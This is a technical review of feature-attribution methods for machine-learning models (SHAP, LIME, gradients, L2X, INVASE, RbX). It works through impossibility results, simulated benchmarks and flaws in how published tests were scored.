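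The rule has limited value for finding relevant features. Kernel SHAP with a baseline of zeros scores $2x_1-3x_2$ at $(10,1)$ as $(20,-3)$, which fails the test but still identifies both features. The gradient passes the test but gives $x_1$ a score of zero on the step. Han and colleagues' case against on/off methods is stronger for periodic functions. For $f=\sin(\pi x_1)$, with a target value of 1 and a baseline of 0, both outputs are zero, so SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of zero although the slope at the target is $-\pi$.

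Their experiments show that the design of a test can determine which method does best. They explained predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added normal noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did.

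### A local baseline for SHAP

SHAP depends on outputs at the baseline, which may be far from the target point. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows close to the target point. A row's weight is $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the target point, measured on the features that the row fills in. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP, and all the scores shrink to zero as $\sigma$ does.

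On the step with standard normal background data, the score of $x_1$ is the weighted share of background rows with output 0. This share is 0.5 for ordinary SHAP. For Neighbourhood SHAP, it is 0.28 with $\sigma=1$, 0.09 with $\sigma=0.5$ and practically zero with $\sigma=0.1$. Moving the target point to $x_1=2$ leaves the ordinary SHAP score at 0.5 but lowers the score with $\sigma=0.5$ to below $10^{-7}$. Neighbourhood SHAP therefore comes closer to local sparsity, but like LIME it needs a width that suits the distance to the jump.

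The width can also change a score's sign. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bike rentals on a hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, because rentals are generally higher on warm days. With a narrow width the score was negative, which matches the data, since rentals fell slightly as temperature rose among days with similar temperatures. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths, which takes no extra queries because only the weights change. They warn that narrow widths make the scores more variable where data are sparse.

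Neighbourhood SHAP has a further cost, which is that it can violate ordinary sparsity when features are correlated. Suppose the background contains only $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, the target point is $(0.5,0.5)$, and $\sigma=1$. When both features come from the background, the squared distance to the first row is 2, so its weight is $e^{-2}$ and $v(\varnothing)=0.88$. When $x_2$ takes its target value, only the distance in $x_1$ counts. The weight rises to $e^{-1}$, and $v(\{2\})=0.73$. The other two values are 1, so

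$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.73-0.88)+(1-1)] \approx -0.07,$$

while $\phi_1\approx0.19$. The model never uses $x_2$, but knowing $x_2$ changes the weights. Computing each row's weight once, from its distance on all features, would avoid this, because the weighted rows would then be an ordinary fixed background.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that dependence on a distant baseline can make attribution scores useless for judging what a model does near the target point. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP with a baseline has both properties, as does integrated gradients on sufficiently smooth models.

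For a sum of one-feature functions, the two properties leave only one possible score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_{0,j}) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j),$$

where $X_j$ follows the baseline distribution. With a single baseline value, the score depends on the function's output at two points and on nothing in between. Take a target value of 0.5, a baseline of −1 and four models that use only $x_1$. All four predict 0.5 at the target point, and straight lines connect their outputs at 0.3 and −1.

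| Output for $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | Output at $x_1=-1$ | Score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal to $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant at 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Equal to $x_1$ | −0.5 | 1 |

The score reveals nothing about whether the output changes near the target point. Suppose a user sees a score of 0 and concludes with probability $p$ that the output is locally sensitive to $x_1$. The user is then right with probability $1-p$ about the first model and $p$ about the second. Since specificity and sensitivity are worst-case rates,

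$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the score also gives a sum of 1. The result holds for any two local behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output.

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood, and one training example there is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight lines outside the neighbourhood. ReLU networks can do this once they are moderately large, but linear models cannot.

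Several things remain possible:

- Exact SHAP scores with a baseline still satisfy ordinary sparsity. A nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, though not that it does so near the target point.
- A baseline that lies entirely inside the neighbourhood escapes the theorem.
- LIME, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and simple feature importance aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The proof doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP either, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.
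- The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores could still be useful for models that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the last possibility on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 inputs. They found the right answers by varying one feature by up to 10% of its range and recording how the output changed. They checked whether the scores showed which features the output was sensitive to and in which direction it moved. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Their version of LIME drew samples from a normal distribution around the target point, so its results may not hold for the LIME package's default settings.

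They also argue that gradients are reliable if the neighbourhood is small enough. In their proof, they choose the neighbourhood's size after fixing the model. This limits what a user can conclude, because for any size chosen in advance, some smooth model is flat at the target point and changes sharply a little further away. The logistic curve with $k=100$ is one such model at $x_1=0.5$ for a neighbourhood of radius 0.6.

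Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and querying the model until the answer is clear. For example, to learn whether the output depends on a feature, a user can try random values of it and see whether the output changes. Guaranteeing the answer requires a limit on how steep the model can be, and takes a lot of computation for combinations of features. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries detect a change of 1% within a 5% range with over 90% sensitivity. The escape distance is a query of the same type that takes less computation.

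### Later results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a broader negative conclusion and cite the impossibility theorem as evidence. They assume the user knows only the model's function class and its prediction at the target point. They call an explanation informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

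By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even if the slope has an upper limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change. SHAP with background data is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. A deep enough tree can match any finite sample of predictions, while tiny leaves that contain none of the sample change its SHAP scores. Explaining any finite number of additional predictions doesn't help.

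The same reasoning applies to simple feature importance when there are at least two features. Escape distances constrain the output only along lines through the target point, and a random sample almost never includes a point on those lines. The nearest input with a different decision, when all features can change, is informative even for deep trees because no closer input changes the decision. However, practical search algorithms rarely guarantee that the input they find is the nearest one.

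Meeting this standard takes more than finding relevant features. A nonzero SHAP score can prove that a tree uses income without ruling out any predictions for other applicants. Günther and colleagues also count only what a user can rule out with certainty, and they accept that explanations can help with debugging and exploration.

*VARSHAP* (2025) tries to remove the dependence on distant behaviour with a local attribution method based on variance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns the choice between models. When two features are strongly correlated, models of nearly equal accuracy can rank them in opposite orders. A refused applicant faces only one model, so their disagreement doesn't make the explanation of that model wrong.

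## Early tests on text classifiers and simulated data

The 2016 paper on LIME tested it on models simple enough to show which features they used, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. A widely reused test from 2018 instead took the relevant features from the formula that generated the data, and applied the explanation methods to neural networks trained on that data. In this test and its later versions, LIME's results ranged from perfect to no better than guessing.

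### Book and DVD reviews

In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews as positive or negative. They had 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and used 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. The features were the words in the review. They limited each model to ten words for any one review, so they knew exactly which words each prediction depended on.

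An explanation could name up to ten words ($K=10$). Its score was its recall, the share of the words used by the model that the explanation named. Ribeiro and colleagues compared four methods:

- *Random choice* named ten words at random.
- *Parzen gradients* named the ten words with the steepest slopes in a smooth imitation of the classifier, the method of Baehrens and colleagues.
- *Greedy removal* repeatedly deleted the word that contributed most to the predicted class. It stopped when the prediction changed or after ten words.
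- *LIME* fitted a ten-word surrogate to 15,000 samples.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. Greedy removal and Parzen gradients did about equally well on logistic regression, but greedy removal did much worse on trees. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the overall recall of Parzen gradients as low and say this is probably because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate. The recall of random choice depends only on the number of different words in the review. If a review has 100 different words, ten chosen at random will include 10% of the relevant ones on average.

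Greedy removal fails on trees because deleting one word often doesn't change the prediction. For example, a tree might classify a review as negative if it contains "boring", and otherwise check for "waste" and classify the review as negative if it finds that. For a review with both words, the tree uses only "boring". But if "boring" is deleted, the tree finds "waste" and makes the same prediction. Deleting "waste" alone has no effect either, so greedy removal can't distinguish either word from the rest of the review. Simple feature importance has the same weakness. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its samples lack both "boring" and "waste".

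Stopping early also lowers greedy removal's recall somewhat. If a logistic regression uses eight words and deleting two of them flips the prediction, the explanation omits the other six.

The Parzen method takes the gradient of an approximation of the model, so the test doesn't show that LIME is better than gradients in general. The exact gradient would have had a recall of 100% on the logistic regressions and 0% on the trees.

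Lemhadri and colleagues cite a result of 90% to 92% for LIME. This is its average recall, the share of relevant words it found, but they describe it as how often LIME identifies exactly the right features. If every prediction used ten words and LIME always missed one, its recall would be 90% even though it never found all ten.

Recall also ignores false positives, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many of the named words were unused.

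Their next experiment penalized false positives only indirectly. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those features changed it. A simulated user then had to judge from the explanation alone whether each prediction was trustworthy. LIME did best on all four kinds of model they tried, but the rules favoured methods that give weights. For greedy removal and random choice, the user rejected a prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature. Ten random features would include at least one about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), so the user would reject that share of predictions regardless of the model. For LIME and Parzen gradients, the user rejected a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy features changed the linear approximation's prediction, so an unused word with a small weight would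 rarely cause a rejection.

### Four simulated problems

*Learning to Explain* introduced L2X, which trains a neural network to select, for each input, the $k$ features that carry the most information about a model's output. The paper compares L2X with other methods on four problems with ten features. Except for one feature in the last problem, every feature follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is 0 or 1, with

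$$P(Y=1\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{g(x)}}.$$

| Problem | $g(x)$ | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | 4 |
| Feature switching | Orange skin on four features or nonlinear additive on four others, depending on a switch | 5, including the switch |

*Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Uçar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) gives this form for the first three problems. In *Learning to Explain*, the probability is proportional to $e^{g(x)}$, which would swap the two outcomes but leave the relevant features the same.

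In XOR, neither feature alone predicts the outcome, because the effect of $x_1$ reverses when $x_2$ changes sign. In orange skin, the outcome depends on whether the first four features lie inside a sphere of radius 2.

The nonlinear additive problem nominally has four relevant features, but the sine term almost always determines the outcome. At $x_1=0.3$ it equals −56, so the other three features would have to add 56 to bring the probability back to ½. The sine term is between −10 and 10 for only about 6% of inputs. For most other inputs, the probability is very close to 0 or 1 whatever the values of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. A method that gives these three features almost no credit may describe the model correctly near the target point, but it gets a lower score for doing so.

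For each problem, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers. They explained its predictions with six methods: L2X, LIME, Kernel SHAP, saliency (the absolute value of the gradient), input times gradient, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those at a reference input. They scored each explanation by the median rank it gave the relevant features, using 10,000 inputs per problem. A perfect median is 1.5 for XOR, 2.5 for the problems with four relevant features, and 3 for feature switching.

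All six methods were close to perfect on orange skin, where LIME and L2X varied least from input to input. DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and L2X did best on XOR, and L2X did best on the other two problems.

LIME's weaker result on XOR fits its default settings, under which the opposite effects of each feature in $x_1x_2$ nearly cancel.

The paper contradicts itself about feature switching. The switch is $x_1$, which comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3. In the description of the data, features 2–5 determine the outcome when $x_1$ comes from the distribution centred at 3, and features 6–9 do so otherwise. The list of relevant features reverses this. If explanations were scored against that list, one that correctly put the five features in use at the top would get a median rank of 7 or 8, worse than the average of 5.5 for a random order.

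The mistake is probably in the list. Uçar and Hajiramezanali, who ran the code that Chen, Stern and colleagues released as *L2X*, describe the data the first way, though they number the features differently. In their account, $x_{10}$ is the switch. When $x_{10}$ comes from the distribution centered at 3, the label depends on features 1–4 through the orange skin formula. Otherwise, the label depends on features 5–8 through the additive formula, and $x_9$ has no effect in either case. Lemhadri and colleagues repeated the reversed list when they reran the test with sparse models.

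### Whether the networks ignored the noise features

Lemhadri and colleagues object that a dense network trained on data from a sparse formula may still use noise features, and that a method which correctly reports this gets a lower score. The 2016 test avoids this problem because the words it counts as relevant come from the fitted models.

*Learning to Explain* considers it safe to assume, from the network's error rate, that it learned the important features and ignored the noise. But the error rate is a poor guide to this. Suppose the network for XOR learned

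$$g(x) = x_1x_2 + 0.1x_7$$

instead of $x_1x_2$. The outcomes are random, so even someone who knew the true formula would misclassify about 37% of inputs. The extra term raises this by only about 0.2 percentage points. On 10,000 test inputs, chance alone typically moves the measured error rate by 0.5 points, so nobody would notice.

The effect on the explanations is much larger. The slope of $g$ is $x_2$ for the first feature, $x_1$ for the second and 0.1 for the seventh, so the gradient ranks $x_7$ above at least one of the two "relevant" features whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ is within 0.1 of zero. This happens for about 15% of inputs. The test would count each of these rankings as a mistake, although the gradient correctly describes the network.

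The results for saliency suggest that something like this happened, because saliency wasn't among the best methods on this problem. If the XOR network had ignored all eight noise features, backpropagation would have given each of them a slope of exactly zero. The slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have been nonzero at almost every input, so saliency would have had a nearly perfect score. Small slopes on the noise features most likely lowered it.

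L2X has an advantage in such a test because it learns from many inputs which features are informative about the output. It is therefore unlikely to select a feature with an effect as small as $0.1x_7$. This helps it recover the formula behind the data, even at inputs where the network's output is more sensitive to $x_7$ than to $x_1$. So the test partly measures how well a method explains the data.

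### Later versions of the test

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) introduced *INVASE*, another method that trains a network to select features. They tested it on six problems with 11 features each, built from the same formulas except that the coefficient of the sine term was 10 instead of 100. In the last three problems, the sign of $x_{11}$ determines which of two formulas applies. Peng, Fang and Li (2023) reprint the results in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*. "Found" is the percentage of relevant features that a method selected, and "false" is the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

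| Problem | SHAP found | SHAP false | LIME found | LIME false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 60.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 | 86.2 |
| Orange skin | 93.3 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nonlinear additive | 90.9 | 9.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| XOR or orange skin | 65.2 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 49.4 |
| XOR or additive | 62.9 | 33.7 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| Orange skin or additive | 71.2 | 28.8 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

LIME did worse on XOR than random selection, which would find 18% of the relevant features. On the last problem it did only slightly better than chance, which would find 45%. It did very well on the nonlinear additive problem, where L2X found only 69%. L2X had done better than LIME in the 2018 test, but the sine term was larger there, so the two problems are different.

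The false-discovery rates are less informative than they seem. In four of the six problems, the two percentages for each method add up to 100. This happens when a method selects exactly as many features as are relevant, so that each relevant feature it misses is replaced by an irrelevant one. The rates therefore don't show how many unused features would have received a nonzero score.

The number of features a method may select can also limit its score. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) still used the six problems, but let L2X select only one feature on XOR, so L2X could find at most one of the two relevant features.

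Lemhadri and colleagues' objection applies to these results too, and INVASE has a further advantage. Covert and colleagues explain that it trains its predictor on the true outcomes rather than on an existing model's outputs. It therefore searches for the features that determine those outcomes, which are the ones the test counts as correct, while LIME and SHAP explain a fitted model.

Yoon and colleagues also added 89 noise features, bringing the total to 100. On XOR, SHAP then found 4% of the relevant features, LIME none and L2X 6%, compared with 2% for random selection. On orange skin, LIME still found all of them and SHAP 95%. The poor results on XOR may be due more to the fitted model than to the explanation methods, since the predictions of a network that never learned the product $x_1x_2$ don't depend on it. INVASE found both features for every input, so the training data contained enough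 information to identify them.

*Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) also reran the six problems, and its results for LIME were almost the opposite of those in the INVASE comparison. LIME scored 100 on XOR and 27.9 on the nonlinear additive problem. Different settings could explain the change on XOR. If LIME samples around the target point and doesn't bin the features, its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the product $x_1x_2$ approach $x_2$ and $x_1$ respectively, which are usually far from zero. A LIME result on these problems therefore means little without the settings and the fitted model.

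Methods that learn to select features often miss the switch in the switching problems. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X and INVASE on the same three pairs of formulas, but changed the sine term to $-10\sin(0.2x_7)$, which is close to $-2x_7$ for typical inputs and so no longer dominates. L2X selected the switch for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the problem, and INVASE for 38% to 47%.

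Both methods train a second network to predict the outcome from the selected features. Which features are selected can indicate which formula applies, so the second network doesn't need the switch. The 2018 test could not have detected that the switch was left out, because an explanation that ranks the other four relevant features first and the switch last still gives the five relevant features a median rank of 3, which is a perfect score.

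## Simulated data with a smooth model and a nearest-neighbour model

Lemhadri and colleagues reran the four problems from *Learning to Explain* with models built to ignore the noise features. Their own method, RbX, recovered every relevant feature in three of the four problems, partly because of how they counted hits. The formulas imply that SHAP should do equally well on the smooth models for those three problems.

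### The experiment

Lemhadri and colleagues used ten features in every problem, with $x_{10}$ as the switch in the fourth. For each problem, they explained two models:

- *The smooth model* was the formula for the true probability.
- *The nonsmooth model* was a nearest-neighbour predictor that averaged the outcomes of the five closest of 1,000 training points. It measured closeness on the relevant features only, since measuring it on all ten would have made the model depend on the noise.

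The simulations compared RbX with simple feature importance, the finite-difference gradient, LIME and SHAP on the same 1,000 target points. The closeness region contained every input whose prediction was on the same side of 0.5 as the target point's prediction. SHAP's baseline set every feature to zero. The description of the simulations doesn't include LIME's settings. Each method's score was its recovery rate.

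### How RbX works

RbX stands for region-based explanations. Lemhadri's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A neural network with feature sparsity* (2021), introduced it as a way to approximate a model's level sets with convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The 2022 version builds a polytope around the target point, one side at a time, and measures how far each feature can change before the point leaves the polytope.

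The user supplies a target point $x_0$, a closeness region and a set of *context points*, which are realistic inputs such as other loan applications. They don't need outcomes. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation across the context points.
2. Query the model at every context point and keep only the points outside the closeness region.
3. Pull each remaining point along a straight line towards $x_0$ until it reaches the edge of the region. A bisection search finds the edge.
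4. Take the pulled-in point closest to $x_0$ and estimate the model's gradient there with finite differences.
5. Draw a flat boundary through that point, at right angles to the gradient, and keep the side that contains $x_0$.
6. Discard every pulled-in point on or beyond the boundary.
7. Repeat from step 4 until no points remain, or until the number of boundaries reaches a limit set by the user.

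A feature's score is its escape distance from the finished polytope. The method differs from simple feature importance only in using the polytope instead of the closeness region.

The product $x_1x_2$ at the origin, where gradients and simple feature importance find neither feature, shows why this helps. Suppose predictions within 0.5 of zero count as close. The context point $(2,1)$ has an output of 2, so RbX pulls it in to $(1, 0.5)$, where the output is 0.5. The point $(1,1)$ moves to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is closer to the origin, so RbX starts there. The gradient at that point is $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the boundary is the line

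$$x_1 + x_2 = 1.41.$$

This line separates the origin from every other edge point in the same quadrant, including $(1, 0.5)$, so RbX discards them all. One boundary in each of the other quadrants completes a diamond. Lemhadri and colleagues ran this example with 500 context points and got four boundaries, with an escape distance of about 1.4 for each feature.

A finite RbX distance means the feature helps determine the edge of the region somewhere near the target point, possibly only in combination with other features. Moving 1.4 along one axis would not alter the prediction. The output at $(1.41, 0)$ is still 0, because the real closeness region extends along the axes forever. The distance is finite because the diamond cuts that region off.

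RbX satisfies sparsity for the same reason as the finite-difference gradient. If the model doesn't use a feature, the estimated slope for that feature is exactly zero at every edge point, so all the boundaries run parallel to the feature's axis and its escape distance is infinite. Lemhadri and colleagues chose flat sides because an ellipsoid around the target point would be closed in every direction and give every feature a finite distance.

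RbX needs many more queries than a gradient. If half of 1,000 context points lie outside the region and each bisection takes 20 queries, RbX uses about 11,000 queries before it draws the first boundary. With ten features, each boundary then takes another 200 queries, which is all that a single finite-difference gradient needs.

### The results

RbX had the highest recovery rate on every problem for both models. Its recovery was perfect on XOR, orange skin and the nonlinear additive problem, but not on feature switching. Gradients and simple feature importance did particularly badly on the nonlinear additive problem. Lemhadri and colleagues show the other results in a chart without printed values.

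In the first three problems, a method may pick as many features as the model uses. A method that satisfies sparsity gives every unused feature a score of zero, so it never picks a wrong one, and its recovery rate is the share of used features with a nonzero score. It could rank the four relevant features in the wrong order, or give one of them a score of $10^{-40}$, and still have a perfect recovery rate.

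Only LIME can pick unused features here, because its scores are almost never exactly zero. This also gives LIME a minimum recovery rate that the other methods lack, because even random scores would recover 20% of the relevant features on XOR and 40% on the next two problems.

### What the formulas imply for the smooth models

The smooth models are explicit formulas, so most of the missing recovery rates can be calculated. The figures below are calculated rather than taken from the experiment, and they assume double-precision arithmetic, an unlimited search for simple feature importance, and the LIME package's default settings with 5,000 samples.

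| Problem | Gradient | Simple feature importance | SHAP, baseline at origin | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 30% |
| Orange skin | 100% | 74% | 100% | near 100% |
| Nonlinear additive | about 65% | about 75% | 100% | about 50% |

**XOR.** The smooth model is $p = 1/(1+e^{x_1x_2})$. Its slope for $x_1$ is $-x_2\,p(1-p)$, which is zero only if $x_2$ is zero, so the gradient finds both features at practically every target point. Simple feature importance also finds both, because moving either feature past zero changes the sign of $x_1x_2$ and so moves the prediction across 0.5.

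For SHAP, the output is ½ whenever either feature has its baseline value of zero. Only the full set of features changes the output, so the two features split the effect equally:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

At $(1,2)$, for example, both score −0.19.

LIME has trouble finding $x_1$ and $x_2$ because each feature's opposite effects nearly cancel. Their limiting scores are between roughly 0.001 and 0.009, depending on the quartile bins, while the sampling noise is about 0.006. LIME would find both features almost every time if it sampled around the target point without binning.

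On the **orange skin** data, the gradient and SHAP both recover the relevant features perfectly. The gradient does so because the slope for each relevant feature is zero only if the feature itself is zero. For SHAP, the origin is the centre of the sphere, so replacing any baseline value with the target value always moves the input outwards and lowers the probability, and contributions cannot cancel.

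Simple feature importance works for target points inside the sphere, because increasing any feature enough moves the point outside. For a point outside, changing a single feature may not be enough to bring it back in. For example, the sum of squares is 4 on the sphere and 7 at the target point $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5)$. Setting any one of the first three features to zero only lowers the sum to 4.75, and setting the fourth to zero lowers it even less. All four distances are therefore infinite, and the recovery rate is zero.

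The sum of squares exceeds 4 for 41% of target points, but not every feature fails at each of these points. A feature fails when the other three squares add up to more than 4, which happens 26% of the time, so the expected recovery rate is 74%. A bisection search could recover fewer features because it can jump across the sphere.

RbX can find a boundary even if changing one feature alone never reaches the sphere. If a context point lies on the line from the target point above towards the sphere's centre, RbX draws the boundary where that line meets the sphere. The escape distances are then about 1.1 for each of the first three features and 3.4 for the fourth.

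**Nonlinear additive.** Here the smooth model is $1/(1+e^{g})$, with

$$g = -100\sin(2x_1)+2|x_2|+x_3+e^{-x_4}.$$

Lemhadri and colleagues attribute the poor results of gradients and simple feature importance to flat regions, where the prediction is numerically equal to 1 all around the target point. This explains the gradient's poor results. Double-precision arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 once $g$ falls below about −37, so the estimated slopes for $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are exactly zero at around 37% of target points. The estimated slope for $x_1$ is nonzero slightly more often, because a step of 0.1 in $x_1$ can change $g$ by up to 20.

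Where $g$ is large and positive, the curve is just as flat, but the output is close to 0, and computers can represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. An output of $10^{-40}$ doesn't round to zero, so its slopes are nonzero and count as hits. If slopes below one millionth counted as zero, the gradient would miss $x_3$ at about nine target points in ten. The calculated 65% is therefore mostly a result of how computers store numbers.

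Flatness is a less convincing explanation for simple feature importance, which can search beyond a flat region. Its trouble is that some features can't reach the boundary alone:

| Target point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.79, 1, 1, 1)$, output near 1 | 0.77 | 48 | 97 | 5.6 |
| $(-0.79, 1, 1, 1)$, output near 0 | 0.80 | ∞ | 103 | ∞ |

At the second point, the model's decision changes only if $g$ falls, but $2|x_2|$ and $e^{-x_4}$ can't go below zero. An unlimited search finds all four features in the first case and two in the second, an average of 75%. A search that stopped at ten standard deviations would find two and one, respectively, an average below 40%. Lemhadri and colleagues don't state a limit.

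Both numbers overstate how useful the explanations are. A change of 48 standard deviations in $x_2$ is meaningless in practice, but it counts as a hit. RbX's perfect score has the same weakness, because RbX estimates the gradient at the edge of the region, where the curve is steep and all four features have a nonzero slope. For the first target point in the table, RbX would give $x_2$ a distance of roughly 13 standard deviations. The true distance is 48. The estimate is lower mainly because a step of 0.1 in $x_1$ skips the steepest part of the curve, which understates how dominant $x_1$ is.

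SHAP benefits from using the origin as its baseline, where $g=1$ and the output is 0.27, in the narrow band where all four features affect the prediction. Changes in $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ therefore affect the output until SHAP switches $x_1$ to its target value. The scores at $(0.79,1,1,1)$ are about 0.85, −0.10, −0.06 and 0.05, so SHAP finds all four features. But $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ have no noticeable effect near the target point, so SHAP gets credit under the scoring rule for effects that occur far from that point.

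A slightly different baseline would reverse the result. If $x_1$ were 0.6 in the baseline, an ordinary value for a standard normal feature, and the other features were still zero, the output would be 1 at the baseline and at every mixture of the baseline with this target point, so all four scores would be zero. The same would happen at most other target points whose output rounds to 1.

LIME finds $x_1$ easily. The other three features have limiting scores of at most about 0.01, below the sampling noise of about 0.015, so LIME fills the three remaining places almost at random from these three and the six unused features. On average, it selects one of these three. Uçar and Hajiramezanali found a similar imbalance when they trained networks to rank the features of this problem across the whole dataset. Their method identified $x_1$ and $x_4$ as the most important, although the formula contains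 four features.

### What a step of 0.1 reaches on a nearest-neighbour model

A nearest-neighbour model has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but the finite-difference estimator compares the model's outputs at two points 0.2 apart. The result is nonzero if the model averages different outcomes at those two points. The number of relevant features affects how often this happens, because 1,000 training points are much sparser in four dimensions than in two.

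On XOR, the five nearest neighbours of a typical target point lie within about 0.13 of it. Two queries 0.2 apart therefore share fewer than one neighbour on average, so the gradient compares two almost separate groups of five outcomes. Most of the difference is noise, since the true slope is rarely above 0.3 while chance differences between the groups give estimates of around 1.5. The gradient should still recover most of the relevant features, because recovery only requires a nonzero score. If the outcomes were coin flips, the two averages would be equal about a quarter of the time, and the jitter would make the score nonzero in some of those cases. However, the sizes and signs of the scores are a poor guide to the true probability.

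On orange skin, the five neighbours extend to a distance of about 0.7, so the two queries usually share four of them. When one neighbour replaces another, their outcomes differ only about a quarter of the time. The estimate is therefore zero at most of the target points, and the gradient, which was perfect on the smooth model for the same problem, should miss a relevant feature more often than it finds it.

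RbX uses the same estimator, but only at edge points, where the output is known to jump. At such a point, a small move replaces one neighbour with another that has a different outcome. The border where this happens is a flat surface halfway between the two neighbours. It is almost never parallel to a feature's axis, so steps of 0.1 in either direction along the axis usually land on opposite sides of it. A feature needs a nonzero slope at only one edge point to get a finite distance, so RbX can be perfect on a model where the ordinary gradient is mostly zero.

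Noise in the training outcomes can help simple feature importance find the features the model uses. A few outcomes are 1 even well outside the sphere, so the search may reach a point where three of the five nearest neighbours have that outcome. The search may also go beyond the range of the training data. Ten standard deviations along $x_2$, the nearest neighbours are training points with unusually large $x_2$, and their other features may be quite different from the target point's. The prediction can change there for reasons unrelated to the formula. Identifying $x_2$ is still correct, since the model uses it, but the result isn't local.

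SHAP's scores can cancel exactly, because the model's output has only six possible values. On XOR, $x_1$ scores zero if

$$v(\{1\}) + v(\{1,2\}) = v(\varnothing) + v(\{2\}).$$

If the four outputs were independent averages of five coin flips, this would happen for about one target point in six. The origin is also a worse baseline for orange skin here than with the smooth model. When the target point lies deep inside the sphere, all its mixtures with the origin do too, so the five neighbours can all have an outcome of 1 at every mixture. In that case, no feature gets any credit.

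### Feature switching

In the fourth problem, the model uses nine features but only five count as relevant at any target point, so the order of the scores matters. The smooth model is a weighted average of the orange skin formula on features 1–4 and the nonlinear additive formula on features 5–8. The weight on orange skin is

$$r(x_{10}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6x_{10}}},$$

which is practically 1 at $x_{10}=3$ and about 0.000000015 at $x_{10}=-3$.

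Each method has its own difficulty:

- *Gradient.* At $x_{10}=-3$, the additive formula determines the prediction, but it is usually so flat that its slopes are even smaller than the leftover slopes from orange skin. The gradient then ranks features 1–4 above most of the features in use.
- *Simple feature importance.* Changing $x_{10}$ alone flips the prediction only if the two formulas disagree about which side of 0.5 it falls on. They agree about half the time, so the switch often gets an infinite distance.
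- *SHAP.* The origin lies exactly on the switch, where $r=\tfrac12$. Until SHAP switches $x_{10}$ to its target value, all eight other features affect the output. At $x_{10}=3$, the unused $x_5$ can score about 0.2, more than most of the features in use.
- *RbX.* Some of its boundaries may come from edge points on the other side of the switch, where the other formula applies. Features from both formulas can then get finite distances.

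Amoukou and Brunel argue more generally that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even with independent features and exact computation.

The published scoring rule makes the results on this problem impossible to interpret. It keeps the reversed list from *Learning to Explain*. When $x_{10}$ is zero or positive, it counts features 5–9 as relevant, but the correct features are 1–4 and 10. Otherwise, it counts features 1–4 and 9, but the correct features are 5–8 and 10. The two lists never overlap, so a perfect explanation would score 0%.

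The rule also counts $x_9$, which the model never uses, instead of the real switch. Uçar and Hajiramezanali's networks, trained on the same kind of data, correctly ranked $x_{10}$ first and $x_9$ last. Under the published rule, no method that satisfies sparsity could score above 80%, which would be enough to explain why RbX wasn't perfect. RbX's lead is real if the rule is only a misprint, but if the experiment used the rule, the highest-scoring method may have been wrong most often.

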